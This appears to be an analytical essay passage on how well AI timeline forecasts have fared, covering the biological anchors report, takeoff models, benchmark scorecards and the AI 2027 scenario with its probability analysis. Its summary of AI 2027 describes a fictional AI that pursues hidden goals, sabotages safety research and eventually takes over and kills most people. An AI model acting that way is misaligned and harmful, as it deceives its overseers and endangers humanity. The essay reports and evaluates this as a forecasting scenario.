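Cotra had acknowledged that she had researched this part of the model least. The blogger Nostalgebraist identified it as a weak point, and Marius Hobbhahn of the safety group Apollo Research objected that the model used single fixed values for the most important rates instead of ranges. The original model gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as the current median. Proper ranges would have raised that probability without adding any new factor.

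### Factors that biological anchors left out

In August 2022, Cotra moved the forecast's median from about 2050 to about 2040 in *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*. One reason was that the earlier report had extended trends in spending and research but left out the possibility that useful AI would attract more investment or take over some of the research.

Another was a wrong parameter. Computation per dollar in 2020 was nearly ten times what Cotra had assumed, but at 3.6-fold annual growth, a factor of ten takes less than two years. Cotra had also changed the milestone, having decided that automating most AI research would be enough for AI to be transformative, even if it couldn't do nearly all remote work.

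Some evidence in 2022 favoured later dates. A study had found that large AI models need more training data than the report assumed. Cotra treated this as a reason to expect later dates, because more data raises the cost of training a model of a given size. One commenter replied that the study had found a more efficient way to train AI, which could only bring the date forward. Cotra was also surprised, almost four months before ChatGPT came out, that companies had not made more commercial use of language models.

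Tom Davidson's 2023 model added the missing feedback. According to the abstract published by Open Philanthropy, Davidson estimated that AI able to do all cognitive tasks would need about 10,000 times as much effective compute as AI able to do 20% of them. The simulation let investment rise and AI help with research, and its median time to go from 20% of tasks to all of them was only three years. Alexander says that adding the feedback moved the median date for AGI from 2053 to 2043.

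Davidson's model also had critics who thought it was too optimistic. Kannegieter pointed to Taiwan's importance to the chip supply, the diminishing returns from having more researchers work in parallel, and the need for another major breakthrough or two in reasoning. These concerns were reasonable, but so far the faster growth of effective compute has mattered more.

*Takeoff speeds update crunch time*, from early 2025, reran Davidson's model with newer data. The original version put full automation of the economy at about 2040.

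| Change to the model | New date |
|---|---|
| Effective compute grows about 12-fold a year instead of 2.5-fold | Late 2034 |
| AGI needs about 5,000 times less effective compute | 2032 |
| Both | Late 2028 |

After allowing for a slowdown in spending, the update settled on about 2030. Faster growth accounts for only about half of the change, which suggests that Alexander is too generous in treating biological anchors as a near success ruined by one bad parameter. The other half depends on an estimate that AI in 2024 could automate about 2.5% of AI research tasks, which is hard to ground in data, according to the update. Its aggressive scenario used 10% and had AI automating every task by the end of 2026, which has not happened.

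| Error in the 2020 report | Type | Effect on the forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithms improve by 30% a year instead of 200% | Wrong parameter | Too late |
| Computation per dollar nearly ten times too low | Wrong parameter | Too late |
| Training runs get longer | Missing factor | Too late |
| AI attracts investment and speeds up research | Missing factor | Too late |
| Models need more data than expected | Wrong parameter | Too early |
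| Outside events, such as regulation, halt progress | Missing factor, left out deliberately | Would be too early |

The largest measured error was therefore parameter uncertainty that the report had not allowed for. The missing feedback had hardly begun to matter when Alexander wrote in February 2026, but METR's estimate for Anthropic suggests it matters now. Nobody has built AGI yet, so the headline date could still be right. When Alexander calls the forecast 20 years too late, he is comparing it with newer forecasts.

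### Scorecards from 2025 and 2026

Shorter-range forecasts can be checked against outcomes. Todd's October 2026 scoring covered forecasts from a panel run by the Forecasting Research Institute, a large survey of AI researchers and Todd's own predictions.

| Question | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030 | 40% at the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
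| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| METR's time horizon at 80% success | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | Most forecasters: 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July |
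| AI solves a famous open problem in mathematics | Median of over 1,000 AI researchers: about 2054 | September 2026 |

Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress the most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less. Company leaders were mostly a little too optimistic, and Todd suggests that something they expected in six months usually took six to 18 months.

The largest errors were in mathematics. The researchers answered the survey in December 2024, less than two years before OpenAI published an AI-generated solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems. The median expert in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help solve, one of these problems by 2040. Todd gave a 7% chance that AI would solve one by the end of 2027.

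Three of Todd's formal forecasts fell within the stated range, and the other two were much too slow. Todd gives two explanations for the misses. The first is that progress had sped up in 2024 and nobody knew in early 2025 whether the faster trend would last, so Todd often chose a figure halfway between the old and new trends. That was a parameter error, since forecasters knew about both trends. The second is a misreading of benchmarks. If scores grow exponentially, a rise from 2% to 4% is as large a step as one from 10% to 20%, but it is easily mistaken for a smaller one. Todd and most other forecasters correctly expected that AI would not yet have large effects on GDP or employment.

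Epoch AI reviewed a different set of forecasts, which 421 people had made for the end of 2025. AI Digest ran the survey and recruited most respondents through its newsletter and posts on X. Nearly three-quarters had some experience in AI, though usually five years or less, and half expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030. Some respondents also gave ranges they thought had an 80% chance of containing the answer.

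| Question | Median forecast | Outcome | Ranges that contained it |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (AI research tasks; 1 is the level of human experts) | 1.1 | 1.13 | 87% |
| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing software) | 88% | 80.9% | 87% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 62% | 82% | 70% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 60% | 72.6% | 86% |
| FrontierMath | 40% | 40.7% | 77% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 58% |
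| Americans who name technology as the country's main problem | 2% | 0.6% | 73% |

These respondents did much better than Todd's superforecasters. Their median forecasts for RE-Bench and FrontierMath were almost exactly right, and their ranges for benchmarks were about as reliable as they claimed. They still underestimated revenue by almost half. The survey had given them an outdated starting figure, but that explains only part of the error. The more optimistic respondents assumed revenue would triple, and tripling the correct figure of $6.4 billion gives $19.2 billion, which is still too low.

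The FrontierMath result also involved some luck. The median forecast was about 30% too low before OpenAI announced its o3 model in December 2024 and about 10% too high afterwards. The announcement gave forecasters important information, and they slightly overreacted to it.

Older forecasts erred in both directions. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that participants in its 2022 tournament underestimated scores on several language and mathematics benchmarks, and that superforecasters underestimated them most. A study published by Open Philanthropy found that users of the forecasting site Metaculus also underestimated benchmark scores, but overestimated growth in computing power, research publications and, to a lesser extent, economic measures. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* scored a 2016 survey of 352 AI researchers and found their forecasts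 "just right" overall, with about as many milestones expected too early as too late.

### What gets into a scorecard

AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) gives the opposite impression from Todd. It tracks "the loudest public predictions about AI", and by August it had settled five of its twelve. Only the prediction that AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 had come true. The other four were too optimistic, including Elon Musk's forecast that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025.

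Widely publicized predictions tend to be bold, so this sample is weak evidence about forecasters in general. A prediction that comes true a year late also counts as a miss, the same as one that never comes true.

The date on which we score forecasts can also bias the results. Suppose that in 2020 one person forecast a milestone for 2025 and another forecast it for 2035. If the milestone has not arrived by the end of 2026, we can mark the first forecast as too early, but we can't yet score the second. If it arrived in 2026, both forecasts are wrong, the second by much more. A list of forecasts whose dates have passed, such as the 1960s predictions, will therefore mostly contain forecasts that were too early. A list of surprising achievements will mostly contain forecasts that were too late, and Todd's mathematics examples are closer to this kind. The fairest sample is a set of questions chosen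 in advance, each with a fixed date, as in the AI Digest survey.

Forecast errors on different benchmarks are also related. Epoch AI notes that scores on FrontierMath and OSWorld tend to rise together with those on the other three benchmarks, perhaps because they all reflect the same general capability. A single advance, such as reasoning models, can therefore push scores above many forecasts at once. Forecasters also influence one another. *Timelines to Transformative AI* warns that similar dates can come from information cascades, in which people adopt forecasts they have heard from others.

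How much several benchmark results should change our view of a group of forecasters depends on whether the results are independent. Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that someone thinks there is a 30% chance that the group systematically underestimates the pace of AI progress. Each benchmark has an 80% chance of beating the group's forecast if it does, and a 50% chance if it doesn't. If five benchmarks all beat their forecasts and the results are independent, the probability that the group underestimates progress rises to 82%. If the results are so closely correlated that they count as one, it rises only to 41%.

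Benchmarks may also overstate how well AI can do real work. Naam argues that their designers favour tasks that a computer can mark as right or wrong, and so leave out the messiness of real work. By Naam's calculation, the task lengths in the original AI 2027 scenario are more than 110 times those that OpenAI and Google find in their own work, at an 80% success rate. If Naam is right, a forecast can be too late about benchmark scores and too early about what AI will do in an office. However, AI revenue has grown faster than almost anyone expected, which is evidence against a simple version of this view, since customers pay for practical help.

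### Politics and culture

Nardo's main evidence that AI forecasters have done worse on politics and culture than on technology is *What 2026 Looks Like*, which Kokotajlo wrote over a weekend in 2021. He correctly predicted that chatbots would write notes to themselves and then turn into agents, and that training runs would be about as large as the ones companies reached in 2024. He also predicted a surge of AI propaganda, AI persuasion that changed people's political views, and an internet split along ideological lines. He has since said that he was mostly wrong about propaganda and persuasion. AI 2027 also predicted that China would bring its AI companies and computing power together by mid-2026, but companies such as DeepSeek and Moonshot still compete independently.

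The pattern is plausible, but there is little evidence for it. Both documents come from Kokotajlo or his team, so they reflect one forecaster's record more than the field's. The technical forecasts that did well also came from an unusually good forecaster, whereas the median AI researcher was off by 28 years on mathematics. Nardo's list of successes includes revenue and how companies shape what chatbots say about their feelings, neither of which is purely technical.

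The AI Digest survey partly supports Nardo. Its respondents were accurate about most benchmarks but expected three times as much public concern about technology as there was. Both they and Kokotajlo thought society would react faster than it did. But forecasters underestimated revenue, so we can't conclude that they always exaggerate AI's effects outside the laboratory.

If Nardo is right that politics will increasingly determine how AI develops, past errors about technical progress become a weaker guide to future errors. Forecasters could respond to the 2024 speed-up by moving to a faster trend line, but they can't use a trend line to predict whether tensions over Taiwan will interrupt the chip supply or whether the United States and China will agree to slow down. Harms's asymmetry matters most here, because governments have more ways to stop AI development than to speed it up much beyond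 what companies already want. But forecasters have little track record of predicting when governments will act, and Kokotajlo's misses suggest that large political reactions can take longer than expected.

### Is a correction justified now?

If forecasts have usually been too slow, one possible correction is to move the next one earlier by the same amount. Cotra's recent record seems to support this. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) describes her January prediction that METR's 50% time horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. The long-run trend implied somewhat less than 20 hours, but she forecast more in case the faster recent trend continued. Within weeks, METR estimated that a new model, Claude Opus 4.6, had a horizon of about 12 hours, up from five. The estimate was very uncertain (the 95% interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours), but Cotra concluded that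 her forecast was probably much too low. Later in the year, the horizon reached about a working week.

Forecasters may also have a motive to change their minds too slowly. In 2022, Cotra acknowledged that a large change would make the original forecast look less reasonable, and suspected that this was holding back the update. Anyone with a well-known forecast would have the same motive, including someone whose forecast was too early.

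But many forecasters have already corrected their forecasts. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the experts and superforecasters on its panel both raised their expectations of AI's impact in the nine months before spring 2026. Todd reports correcting both mistakes by the end of 2025 and forecasting more accurately afterwards. In November, the AI Futures Project moved its dates much earlier. The errors of 2025 are therefore weak evidence about whether these newer forecasts are still too slow.

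The size and direction of any correction should therefore depend on whose forecast it is. There is good reason to expect the dates in a 2024 survey to be too late, whereas company leaders' dates should be moved somewhat later. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* similarly concluded that these leaders have been among the most accurate about recent progress but still too optimistic. For AI 2027, Lifland and Kokotajlo originally found that progress in 2025 was about 65% as fast as in the scenario. At that pace, the scenario's takeoff would run from late 2027 to mid-2029 instead of during 2027, before allowing for slower growth in computing power and staff.

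Forecasters can also easily make the same correction twice. A forecaster who switches from METR's doubling time since 2019 (196 days) to the one since 2024 (89 days) already assumes progress 2.2 times as fast. Moving the forecast earlier again because "AI forecasts are usually too slow" would count the 2024 acceleration twice, unless the forecaster has separate evidence that progress will speed up further. METR's findings at Anthropic may be such evidence, and they deserve weight for what they show about AI research, whether or not earlier forecasts were too slow.

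## How much confidence does a detailed AI scenario deserve?

A scenario contains dozens of claims in sequence, and some can be wrong while others are right. Allowing for out-of-model error therefore takes more than moving a date or widening a range.

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) describes a fictional American company, OpenBrain, and its Chinese rival, DeepCent. Until the end of 2026, AI mostly gets better at coding and starts to speed up AI research. In early 2027, when OpenBrain is close to automating its coding, China steals the company's model weights (the learned numbers that make up an AI model). Over the rest of the year, AI improves itself until it is far more capable than any human. Staff find signs that it has goals of its own and is sabotaging safety research. Somebody leaks a memo to the *New York Times*, and a committee of officials and executives votes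 on whether to slow down.

The story then splits into two endings. In the "race" ending, the company carries on, AI gradually takes over running the government and the economy, and in 2030 it kills almost everyone with a biological weapon. In the "slowdown" ending, the company uses its lead of a few months to switch to a safer design, which works.

Lifland and his coauthors wrote AI 2027 one period at a time until they reached an ending, then threw the draft away and started again. They also ran about 25 tabletop exercises, in which people play companies and governments, and took comments from more than 100 people. They wrote the race ending first. In AXRP's podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, Lifland said they added a second ending to show what success might require, and because a single ending could have made them look more certain than they were. They tried to write a version with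 a longer slowdown, but couldn't find international politics that would plausibly allow it.

The year in AI 2027's title was its authors' mode, not their median. When they began writing in 2024, 2027 was roughly Kokotajlo's median date for AI that could do all human work. His median had moved later by the time they published, but they kept 2027 because it was still close to the most likely single year, and changing the story to 2028 or 2029 would have meant a lot of rewriting. The authors therefore thought that events would probably go more slowly than in their scenario, and they added a note saying so in November 2025, after many readers had taken the title as a prediction.

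### Four claims in one story

A reader can judge at least four claims in AI 2027: the exact story, the order of the main events, the pace, and the broad claim that companies will automate AI research within some number of years.

Omissions affect some of a scenario's claims more than others. Suppose the scenario leaves out ten possible surprises, each with an independent 20% chance of happening. Any of the ten would change something in the story. Four would each change the pace by more than half, two would each change the order of the main events, and one would stop companies from automating AI research for at least 15 years.

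| Claim | Surprises that would make it false | Chance that none of them happens |
|---|---|---|
| The exact story, including the theft, the leak and the vote | 10 | 11% |
| The pace, with superintelligence about a year after automated coding | 4 | 41% |
| The order, with coding automated first, then research, then superintelligence | 2 | 64% |
| The broad claim, that companies automate AI research within 15 years | 1 | 80% |

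These figures assume that the scenario is right about everything else. A single model weight for "AI 2027" makes little sense, because the same scenario can be adequate for one question and inadequate for another. For example, China's failure to merge its AI companies by mid-2026 made part of the exact story false but is weak evidence about when AI will automate research. A war over Taiwan could make the scenario's pace wrong as well. Only something like a lasting international ban, or a limit on what AI can learn, would make the broad claim false.

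Kokotajlo's 2021 scenario had errors of this kind, with some events described correctly but dated wrongly. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, the scenario placed American controls on chip exports in mid-2024 and AI that could beat people at the board game Diplomacy in 2025. Both arrived in late 2022.

Critics of AI 2027 also disagree with different parts of it. Inference Magazine's 2025 review, *AI 2027*, accepted that AI research will be automatable at some point but rejected the pace. It estimated that a superhuman coder could arrive at any time from 2027 to 2035 and would speed up research by a factor of 1.2 to 3, compared with 5 in the scenario. Its main reason was that researchers already have more ideas than they have computing power to test. In March 2027 the fictional company runs 200,000 copies of its coder, which the review calculated would leave only about 25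 high-end chips for each.

The review also objected that a concrete story hides how unsure its authors were. Lifland's 80% range for the time AI would need to master one of the required skills ran from two weeks to 18 months. His range for the time it would need to become fast and cheap enough ran from one month to four years. A story can show readers only one value from each range.

Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of AI companies, called the scenario "a work of fiction, not a work of science", as Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026) reports in a summary of an *MIT Technology Review* article. That is a fair description of the theft and the vote in the story, but it doesn't settle the broad claim, which someone could believe without having read the story.

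### Why detail makes a story less likely

The conjunction rule of probability says that two things can't be more likely together than either is alone. In symbols:

P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B | A)

The second factor is at most 1, so adding B can't raise the probability. The same is true of every detail added to a scenario.

People often think that added detail makes a description more likely to be true. In 1983 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman published an experiment about Linda, an invented woman who had studied philosophy and cared about social justice. They asked students whether Linda was more likely to be a bank teller, or a bank teller who was active in the feminist movement. About 85% chose the second answer, which can't be more likely because every feminist bank teller is also a bank teller. Psychologists call this mistake the conjunction fallacy.

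Tversky and Kahneman found the same thing among professional forecasters. In 1982 they asked one group to estimate the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations the following year. A second group estimated the chance of both that suspension and a Soviet invasion of Poland. The second group's typical estimate was about three times as high, even though its event could not happen unless the first group's did too. Some of the students may have taken "bank teller" to mean one who was not a feminist, which would make their answer reasonable. A similar reading can't explain the forecasters' answers, because neither group saw the other's question.

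The invasion makes the break in relations easier to believe because it supplies a cause, and a good scenario supplies a cause for every event. Lifland told AXRP that one advantage of a scenario is that the subject "feels more pressing or real" than in an abstract argument. That helps if readers had been ignoring a real possibility, but it can also make them overestimate the likelihood of the scenario's particular version of it.

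Small doubts about each step of a scenario add up quickly. If a story has ten independent steps, each with a 90% chance of happening, the chance that all ten happen is 0.9^10, or about 35%. The consultant Johannes Haus runs an independent tracker that divides AI 2027 into 66 testable hypotheses. If each hypothesis had an independent 90% chance of coming true, the chance that all 66 did would be about 0.1%.

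A scenario can't be more likely than its least likely detail. The authors had to choose specific goals for their AI, and Lifland recalled giving those goals a probability of perhaps 10% or 20%, so the full scenario can't be more likely than that.

Choosing the likeliest event at every step causes another problem, which Lifland also raised. Suppose something extraordinary has a 3% chance of happening each month. An author who always picks the likelier option will leave it out every time, but the chance of at least one such event in the 33 months from April 2025 to the end of 2027 is 63%. A story made entirely of likely steps can therefore be unusually uneventful as a whole. Lifland thought AI 2027 probably should have included more surprises, although critics would then have pointed out, correctly, that each one was improbable.

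One standard for judging a scenario comes from a workshop that Kokotajlo and Lifland ran before writing AI 2027. *A 2032 Takeoff Story* (Dean, 2025), a later scenario by their co-author, includes the workshop's instructions. Participants had to write a story that seemed to them at least as likely as any other story with similar detail. This standard is sensible because a story doesn't fail it for being specific. But a story with a probability of 0.1% can meet it if every similarly detailed alternative is less likely.

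### Steps that depend on each other

The 35% figure applies only if the steps are independent, and the steps in an AI scenario rarely are. If one step happens, the next usually becomes more likely. For example, better coding agents bring in revenue, which pays for chips, which help train better agents.

To find the probability of a scenario, a forecaster should multiply the chance of the first step by the chance of the second given the first, then by the chance of the third given both, and so on. Suppose a forecaster gives a 40% chance that AI automates coding by the end of 2027 and a 35% chance that it automates research by the end of 2028. Multiplying the two gives 14%. But if AI had automated coding by the end of 2027, progress would have been fast, so the forecaster might then give research automation an 80% chance. That makes the chance of both 32%.

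A long scenario can be more likely when its steps share a cause than when they are independent. Suppose investment in AI has an even chance of staying high. If it does, each of ten steps has a 99% chance of happening, and if it doesn't, each has an 81% chance. Each step still has a 90% chance overall, but the chance of all ten happening is 51%, compared with 35% if the steps were independent.

So a critic who multiplies the probabilities of a scenario's steps has to estimate each one assuming that the earlier steps have happened, rather than just giving each a modest probability. This is hard to do honestly, because people who doubt the first step often go on doubting the later ones as though the first had never happened.

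Correlation can also make a story less likely. Dean thinks a fast takeoff favours the United States, which starts with more computing power, and a slow one favours China, which has more robots and would have time to catch up. Suppose fast and slow takeoffs are equally likely, and the United States ends up ahead in 80% of the fast cases and 40% of the slow ones. It then ends up ahead in 60% of all cases, so someone who assumed independence would put the probability of a slow takeoff with an American lead at 0.5 × 60%, or 30%. The correct probability is 0.5 × 40%, or 20%.

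The exact story is still unlikely. High investment makes it more likely that AI will automate research, but it has little effect on whether somebody leaks a memo to a particular newspaper.

### Several routes to one outcome

The other reply to the conjunction argument is that a scenario's outcome can happen even if the events leading to it in the scenario don't. Suppose, for example, that there are three routes by which companies could first automate AI research by 2032.

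| Route | Chance |
|---|---|
| Coding agents improve until they can do research, as in AI 2027 | 25% |
| Somebody invents a much more efficient way to train AI | 10% |
| AI gradually learns research on the job | 5% |
| Total | 40% |

The exact story happens only if the first route succeeds and several other details also hold. Suppose China steals the weights in 40% of the cases where the first route succeeds, a joint committee takes the main decision in 40% of those, and the vote comes at the stage the story describes in half of the remaining cases. The probability of the story is then 0.25 × 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.5, or 2%, which is one-twentieth of the probability of the outcome.

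This is why disproving a scenario's details changes the probability of its outcome so little. If we learn only that the exact story is false, we remove 2 percentage points from both the outcome and the total, and the outcome's probability falls from 40% to 38/98, or 39%. If we learn that coding agents will not get there by 2032, it falls to 15/75, or 20%. Critics who want to change readers' minds about the outcome should therefore argue about whole routes to it.

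A weakness of this reply is that anyone can invent more routes, so each one needs some reason to think it could work. Three routes with a combined probability of 40% are better evidence than thirty stories that all use the same route. These numbers are invented, and someone who thought the same obstacle blocked all three routes would be right to give a much lower total.

### How AI 2027 has scored

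In February 2026 Lifland and Kokotajlo compared the scenario's predictions for 2025 with what had happened. For each numerical prediction, they calculated how fast reality had moved relative to the scenario. Overall, it had moved at about 65% of the scenario's pace. They judged most of the qualitative predictions to be on schedule.

The individual results varied widely:

| Measure | AI 2027 | What happened |
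|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Verified, a test of fixing software | 85% by mid-2025, up from 72% | 74.5% |
| OpenAI's annualized revenue at the end of 2025 | $18 billion for the leading company | About $20 billion |
| Valuation of the leading company | $500 billion in June 2025 | OpenAI reached it by October 2025 |
| METR's time horizon at 80% success | Two different curves | 1.04 times the pace of one, 0.66 times the pace of the other |
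| Speed-up of AI software research | A larger speed-up by the end of 2025 | 17% of the predicted pace |

The time horizon has two curves because the graph the team first published contained an error. The lower score compares actual progress with the published graph, and the higher one compares it with a central run of the model at the scenario's speed. Depending on the curve, someone could honestly report that AI was ahead of schedule on this measure or a third behind.

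The overall figure also depends on the averaging method. Lifland and Kokotajlo preferred to average within categories first, which gave between 58% and 66%. Counting each prediction separately gave a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. Averaging by category stops a subject with many predictions from dominating the result, but it can hide differences within a category. Revenue and valuation shared a category that scored about 80%, although valuation alone scored only 44%.

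Even the deadlines were ambiguous. A co-author said in a comment on *Agents Lag Behind AI 2027's Schedule* that "mid 2025" meant the end of August, but conceded that the scenario never made this clear and that readers could naturally take it to mean the middle of the period.

By August 2026 the estimate had risen to between 70% and 90%, depending on the metrics and averaging method. Part of the rise may be because Lifland and colleagues dropped the benchmark predictions for mid-2025, which included the poor result on SWE-Bench Verified, and the predictions about computing power for late 2025. Removing old predictions makes sense for measuring the current pace, but the February and August figures are therefore not strictly comparable.

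The August review also found clearer misses. The team saw no sign that China had merged its AI projects or prioritised getting chips, although Chinese models were about as far behind as predicted. The team also doubted that American companies had reached the level of security described in the scenario. The scenario's largest numerical error concerned public attention to AI, which had not risen at all in the survey the team had chosen. The team thought AI had become more prominent and wondered whether it had picked the wrong survey. That may be true, but readers have reason to be sceptical when a forecaster changes the measure after seeing the result.

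Outside checks found a similar division. According to Newsroom America, *MIT Technology Review* judged the scenario largely correct on revenue, electricity use, data-centre spending, coding and hacking. But the stock market had not risen by the predicted 30%, and the predicted protest of 10,000 people against AI in Washington had not taken place.

If events moved at 65% of the scenario's pace, its takeoff would still begin by mid-2028, after allowing for slower growth in computing power and staff. Lifland, one of the scenario's main authors, originally gave a median of 2030 for a superhuman coder, so events could run well behind the scenario's schedule and still be ahead of his forecast.

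### The disputed score for research speed-up

The newsletter Second Thoughts argued in 2026 that the most important prediction was "uplift", the amount by which AI speeds up its own development, because everything the scenario describes for 2027 depends on it. Uplift had scored 17%. Much of the 65% came from benchmarks and data centres, which, according to the newsletter, had less to do with what AI could do in the real world.

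Lifland and Kokotajlo replied in the comments that the 17% was easy to misread. When they wrote the scenario, they overestimated how much AI was already helping in early 2025. Soon afterwards, METR published a trial in which experienced developers thought AI had made them 20% faster but were 19% slower. The scenario team lowered its estimate for early 2025, and its new estimate of uplift at the end of the year was only about as high as its original estimate for the start.

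A simplified example shows how much the starting point matters. Suppose the scenario predicted that uplift would rise from 1.2 to 1.5, and the team later decides that it rose from 1.0 to 1.25. Uplift has then gained 0.05 of the predicted 0.3 (17%) if measured from the old starting point, or 0.25 (83%) if measured from the new one.

The 83% describes how fast uplift is growing, which supports Kokotajlo's view that the line had the right slope but started too low. The 17% describes how far reality is behind the scenario, which also matters because a lower starting point delays the date when AI takes over research. Second Thoughts corrected its description of the figure, but its argument for giving uplift more weight still holds.

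According to Lifland and colleagues, METR's estimate for Anthropic in November put AI's contribution to progress five months ahead of the scenario. The prediction that had looked worst in February now looked better than most. Some of that change must be real acceleration, but the two assessments used different evidence, and a measure that can move this far in nine months shouldn't be the only one used to judge the scenario. People who dismissed the scenario in February because of the 17% should have changed their minds in November, though the unreliability of earlier estimates is also a reason to be cautious about the November figure.

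### What tracking can reveal

The pattern of hits and misses can show where a scenario has left something out. If everything runs at 75% of the predicted speed, the assumed pace was probably too fast, which is an error in a parameter. If benchmarks and revenue keep to the schedule but governments and the public do not react, the scenario probably lacks something about how people respond to AI. Events have been closer to this second pattern.

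A reader in Hamburg started a tracker of AI 2027's predictions. After a year, *AI 2027 Tracker One Year of Predictions vs Reality* listed 27 of 53 as confirmed, ahead or on track. That was 61% of the 44 that could be tested by then. Most predictions about capabilities were behind schedule, but several about security were ahead of schedule. AI 2027 predicted an AI that was highly skilled at hacking in early 2027. About a year before that, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview found thousands of unknown software flaws, an ability that emerged as a side effect of training for code and reasoning.

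The scenario ties dangerous hacking skills to a certain stage of general progress, but those skills arrived before it. A reader who used the scenario to decide when to prepare for hacking attacks would have prepared too late, even though the scenario predicted faster overall progress than actually occurred.

However, tracking a scenario's predictions can reveal a missing factor only after it has affected something the scenario mentions. For example, data from 2025 would not show a war that begins in late 2027, or an obstacle that appears only when AI tries to run a whole research programme.

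For the same reason, early agreement is weak evidence about the later stages. Until early 2027, AI 2027 mostly extends trends that many people expected to continue. After that, it depends on AI improving itself. One reader of the newsletter Second Thoughts called these "really two stories" and complained that the first does not imply the second. The newsletter argued that people who expect an explosion in AI progress and people who expect a more complicated path mostly agree about what will happen before AI reaches a very high level.

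Suppose a reader gives the explosive view a 30% chance of being right, and thinks the early predictions had an 80% chance of doing this well if it is right and a 70% chance if it is wrong. By Bayes' rule, the predictions' success raises the reader's probability only to 33%. More predictions of this kind would add little evidence, since benchmark scores tend to rise together.

Lifland objected to an earlier wording of the newsletter's claim that said the views did not diverge at all. He expects useful evidence before then, although people will have to look for it and interpret it carefully. The obvious evidence to look for is a speed-up in research. If a large speed-up had a 40% chance on the explosive view and an 8% chance otherwise, observing one would raise the same reader's confidence in the explosive view from 30% to 68%. Second Thoughts was therefore right about which measure to watch,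 even if the value it reported soon went out of date.

Other forecasters are less convinced. The Forecasting Research Institute gives a 26% chance that automated research will drive a "fast year" of AI development by the end of 2027, according to Newsroom America. That estimate is about pace, and a low probability by 2027 is compatible with a high one for the following decade.

Checking a scenario against events may also get harder when it matters most. The decisive events in AI 2027 mostly take place inside a company. *MIT Technology Review* noted that companies may stop releasing their best models if AI becomes more valuable as an internal tool than as a product, which would leave outsiders with little to compare with the scenario.

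### What more scenarios add

A single scenario shows only one combination of assumptions, but comparing it with a second can show which of them the outcome depends on. AI 2027 allows this comparison for one decision, a vote, by giving two endings. Both endings share everything before the vote, so comparing them can't help a reader who doubts that 2027 will resemble the scenario at all.

Dean's 2032 scenario changes more. Companies don't automate coding until 2032, because AI that can handle month-long tasks on METR's older tests manages only eight-hour tasks on more realistic ones. The story then splits into two branches. In the fast one, an American company's AI invents learning methods that are about 1,000 times more data-efficient. In the slow one, AI learns on the job, and China's lead in robots and manufacturing gives it time to overtake the United States. Both branches start from the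 same milestone but have different winners, which a single story could not have shown.

Writing the scenario, which took Dean three days, also changed his forecasts. He had used his median dates for China's progress in making advanced chips, but after talking to experts he decided they were closer to his 30th percentile, meaning that progress would probably be slower. An author who has to date every event finds out which dates they have never thought about, even if the story is unlikely.

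AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* is a recommendation. In its scenario, the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence until 2040; without their intervention, it would have arrived in 2030. Governments ignoring the plan would not make it a bad forecast, so it should not be graded in the same way as *AI 2027*. It is still useful to forecasters because it describes in detail the deliberate slowdown that the team's timelines have excluded since August 2026.

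The three scenarios, dated 2027, 2032 and 2040, are less independent than their range of dates might suggest. Dean helped to write all of them, and *AI 2040 Plan A Thread* lists six authors for the newest, four of whom also wrote AI 2027. In all three, AI that can do AI research leads to superintelligence within a few years unless governments prevent it. If something that none of the scenarios considers blocks that step, all three will be wrong, and the range of dates doesn't reflect that risk.

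Readers can sometimes find what a team has missed. One admirer of AI 2040 pointed out that it considers many political possibilities but not a US government takeover of the country's AI companies. The reader argued that the government has the legal means and that voters might welcome it. Whether or not a takeover is likely, it would change who controls AI and how any deal with China worked.

Scenarios from other groups help more if they begin from different assumptions. CFG, a European think tank, published five, including one in which AI capabilities plateau and one in which a few companies gather most of the power. It listed the main uncertainties, combined their possible values and consulted outside experts, which made it less likely to write five versions of one expected future. The scenarios are only partly independent, because CFG also took informal feedback from existing scenario projects,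 including AI 2027.

As with a list of models, the probabilities for a set of scenarios should add up to less than 100%. If a team gives three broad scenarios probabilities of 40%, 35% and 25%, but there is a 20% chance that all three are wrong because they leave out the same thing, the team should lower those probabilities to 32%, 28% and 20% and reserve the remaining 20% for a future it has not described.

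## What if the chance of an unknown factor cannot be given a number?

A team that reserves a 20% probability for futures it has not described needs a basis for that figure. Past error rates are some help, but most come from other fields. Some economists and philosophers go further and argue that any probability given to factors nobody has thought of would be meaningless.

The economist Frank Knight drew the distinction behind this view in *Risk, Uncertainty and Profit* (1921). He used "risk" for cases where people can work out the odds, either by calculation, as with dice, or from a long record of similar cases. An insurer, for example, can estimate how many houses will burn down this year without knowing which ones. He used "uncertainty" for situations too unusual to group with others, such as the launch of a new kind of business. People still form opinions about how these will turn out,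 but they have no statistics to check their opinions against.

Researchers now often use the term "deep uncertainty". In *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (2003), Robert Lempert, Steven Popper and Steven Bankes of RAND, an American research institute, applied it to decisions where people don't know, or can't agree on, how actions lead to outcomes, how likely the important factors are, or how to value the outcomes. AI policy has all three problems. People disagree about whether regulation would make AI safer, when AI will automate research, and how to weigh a risk of extinction against the benefits of faster progress.

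### Do choices reveal a probability?

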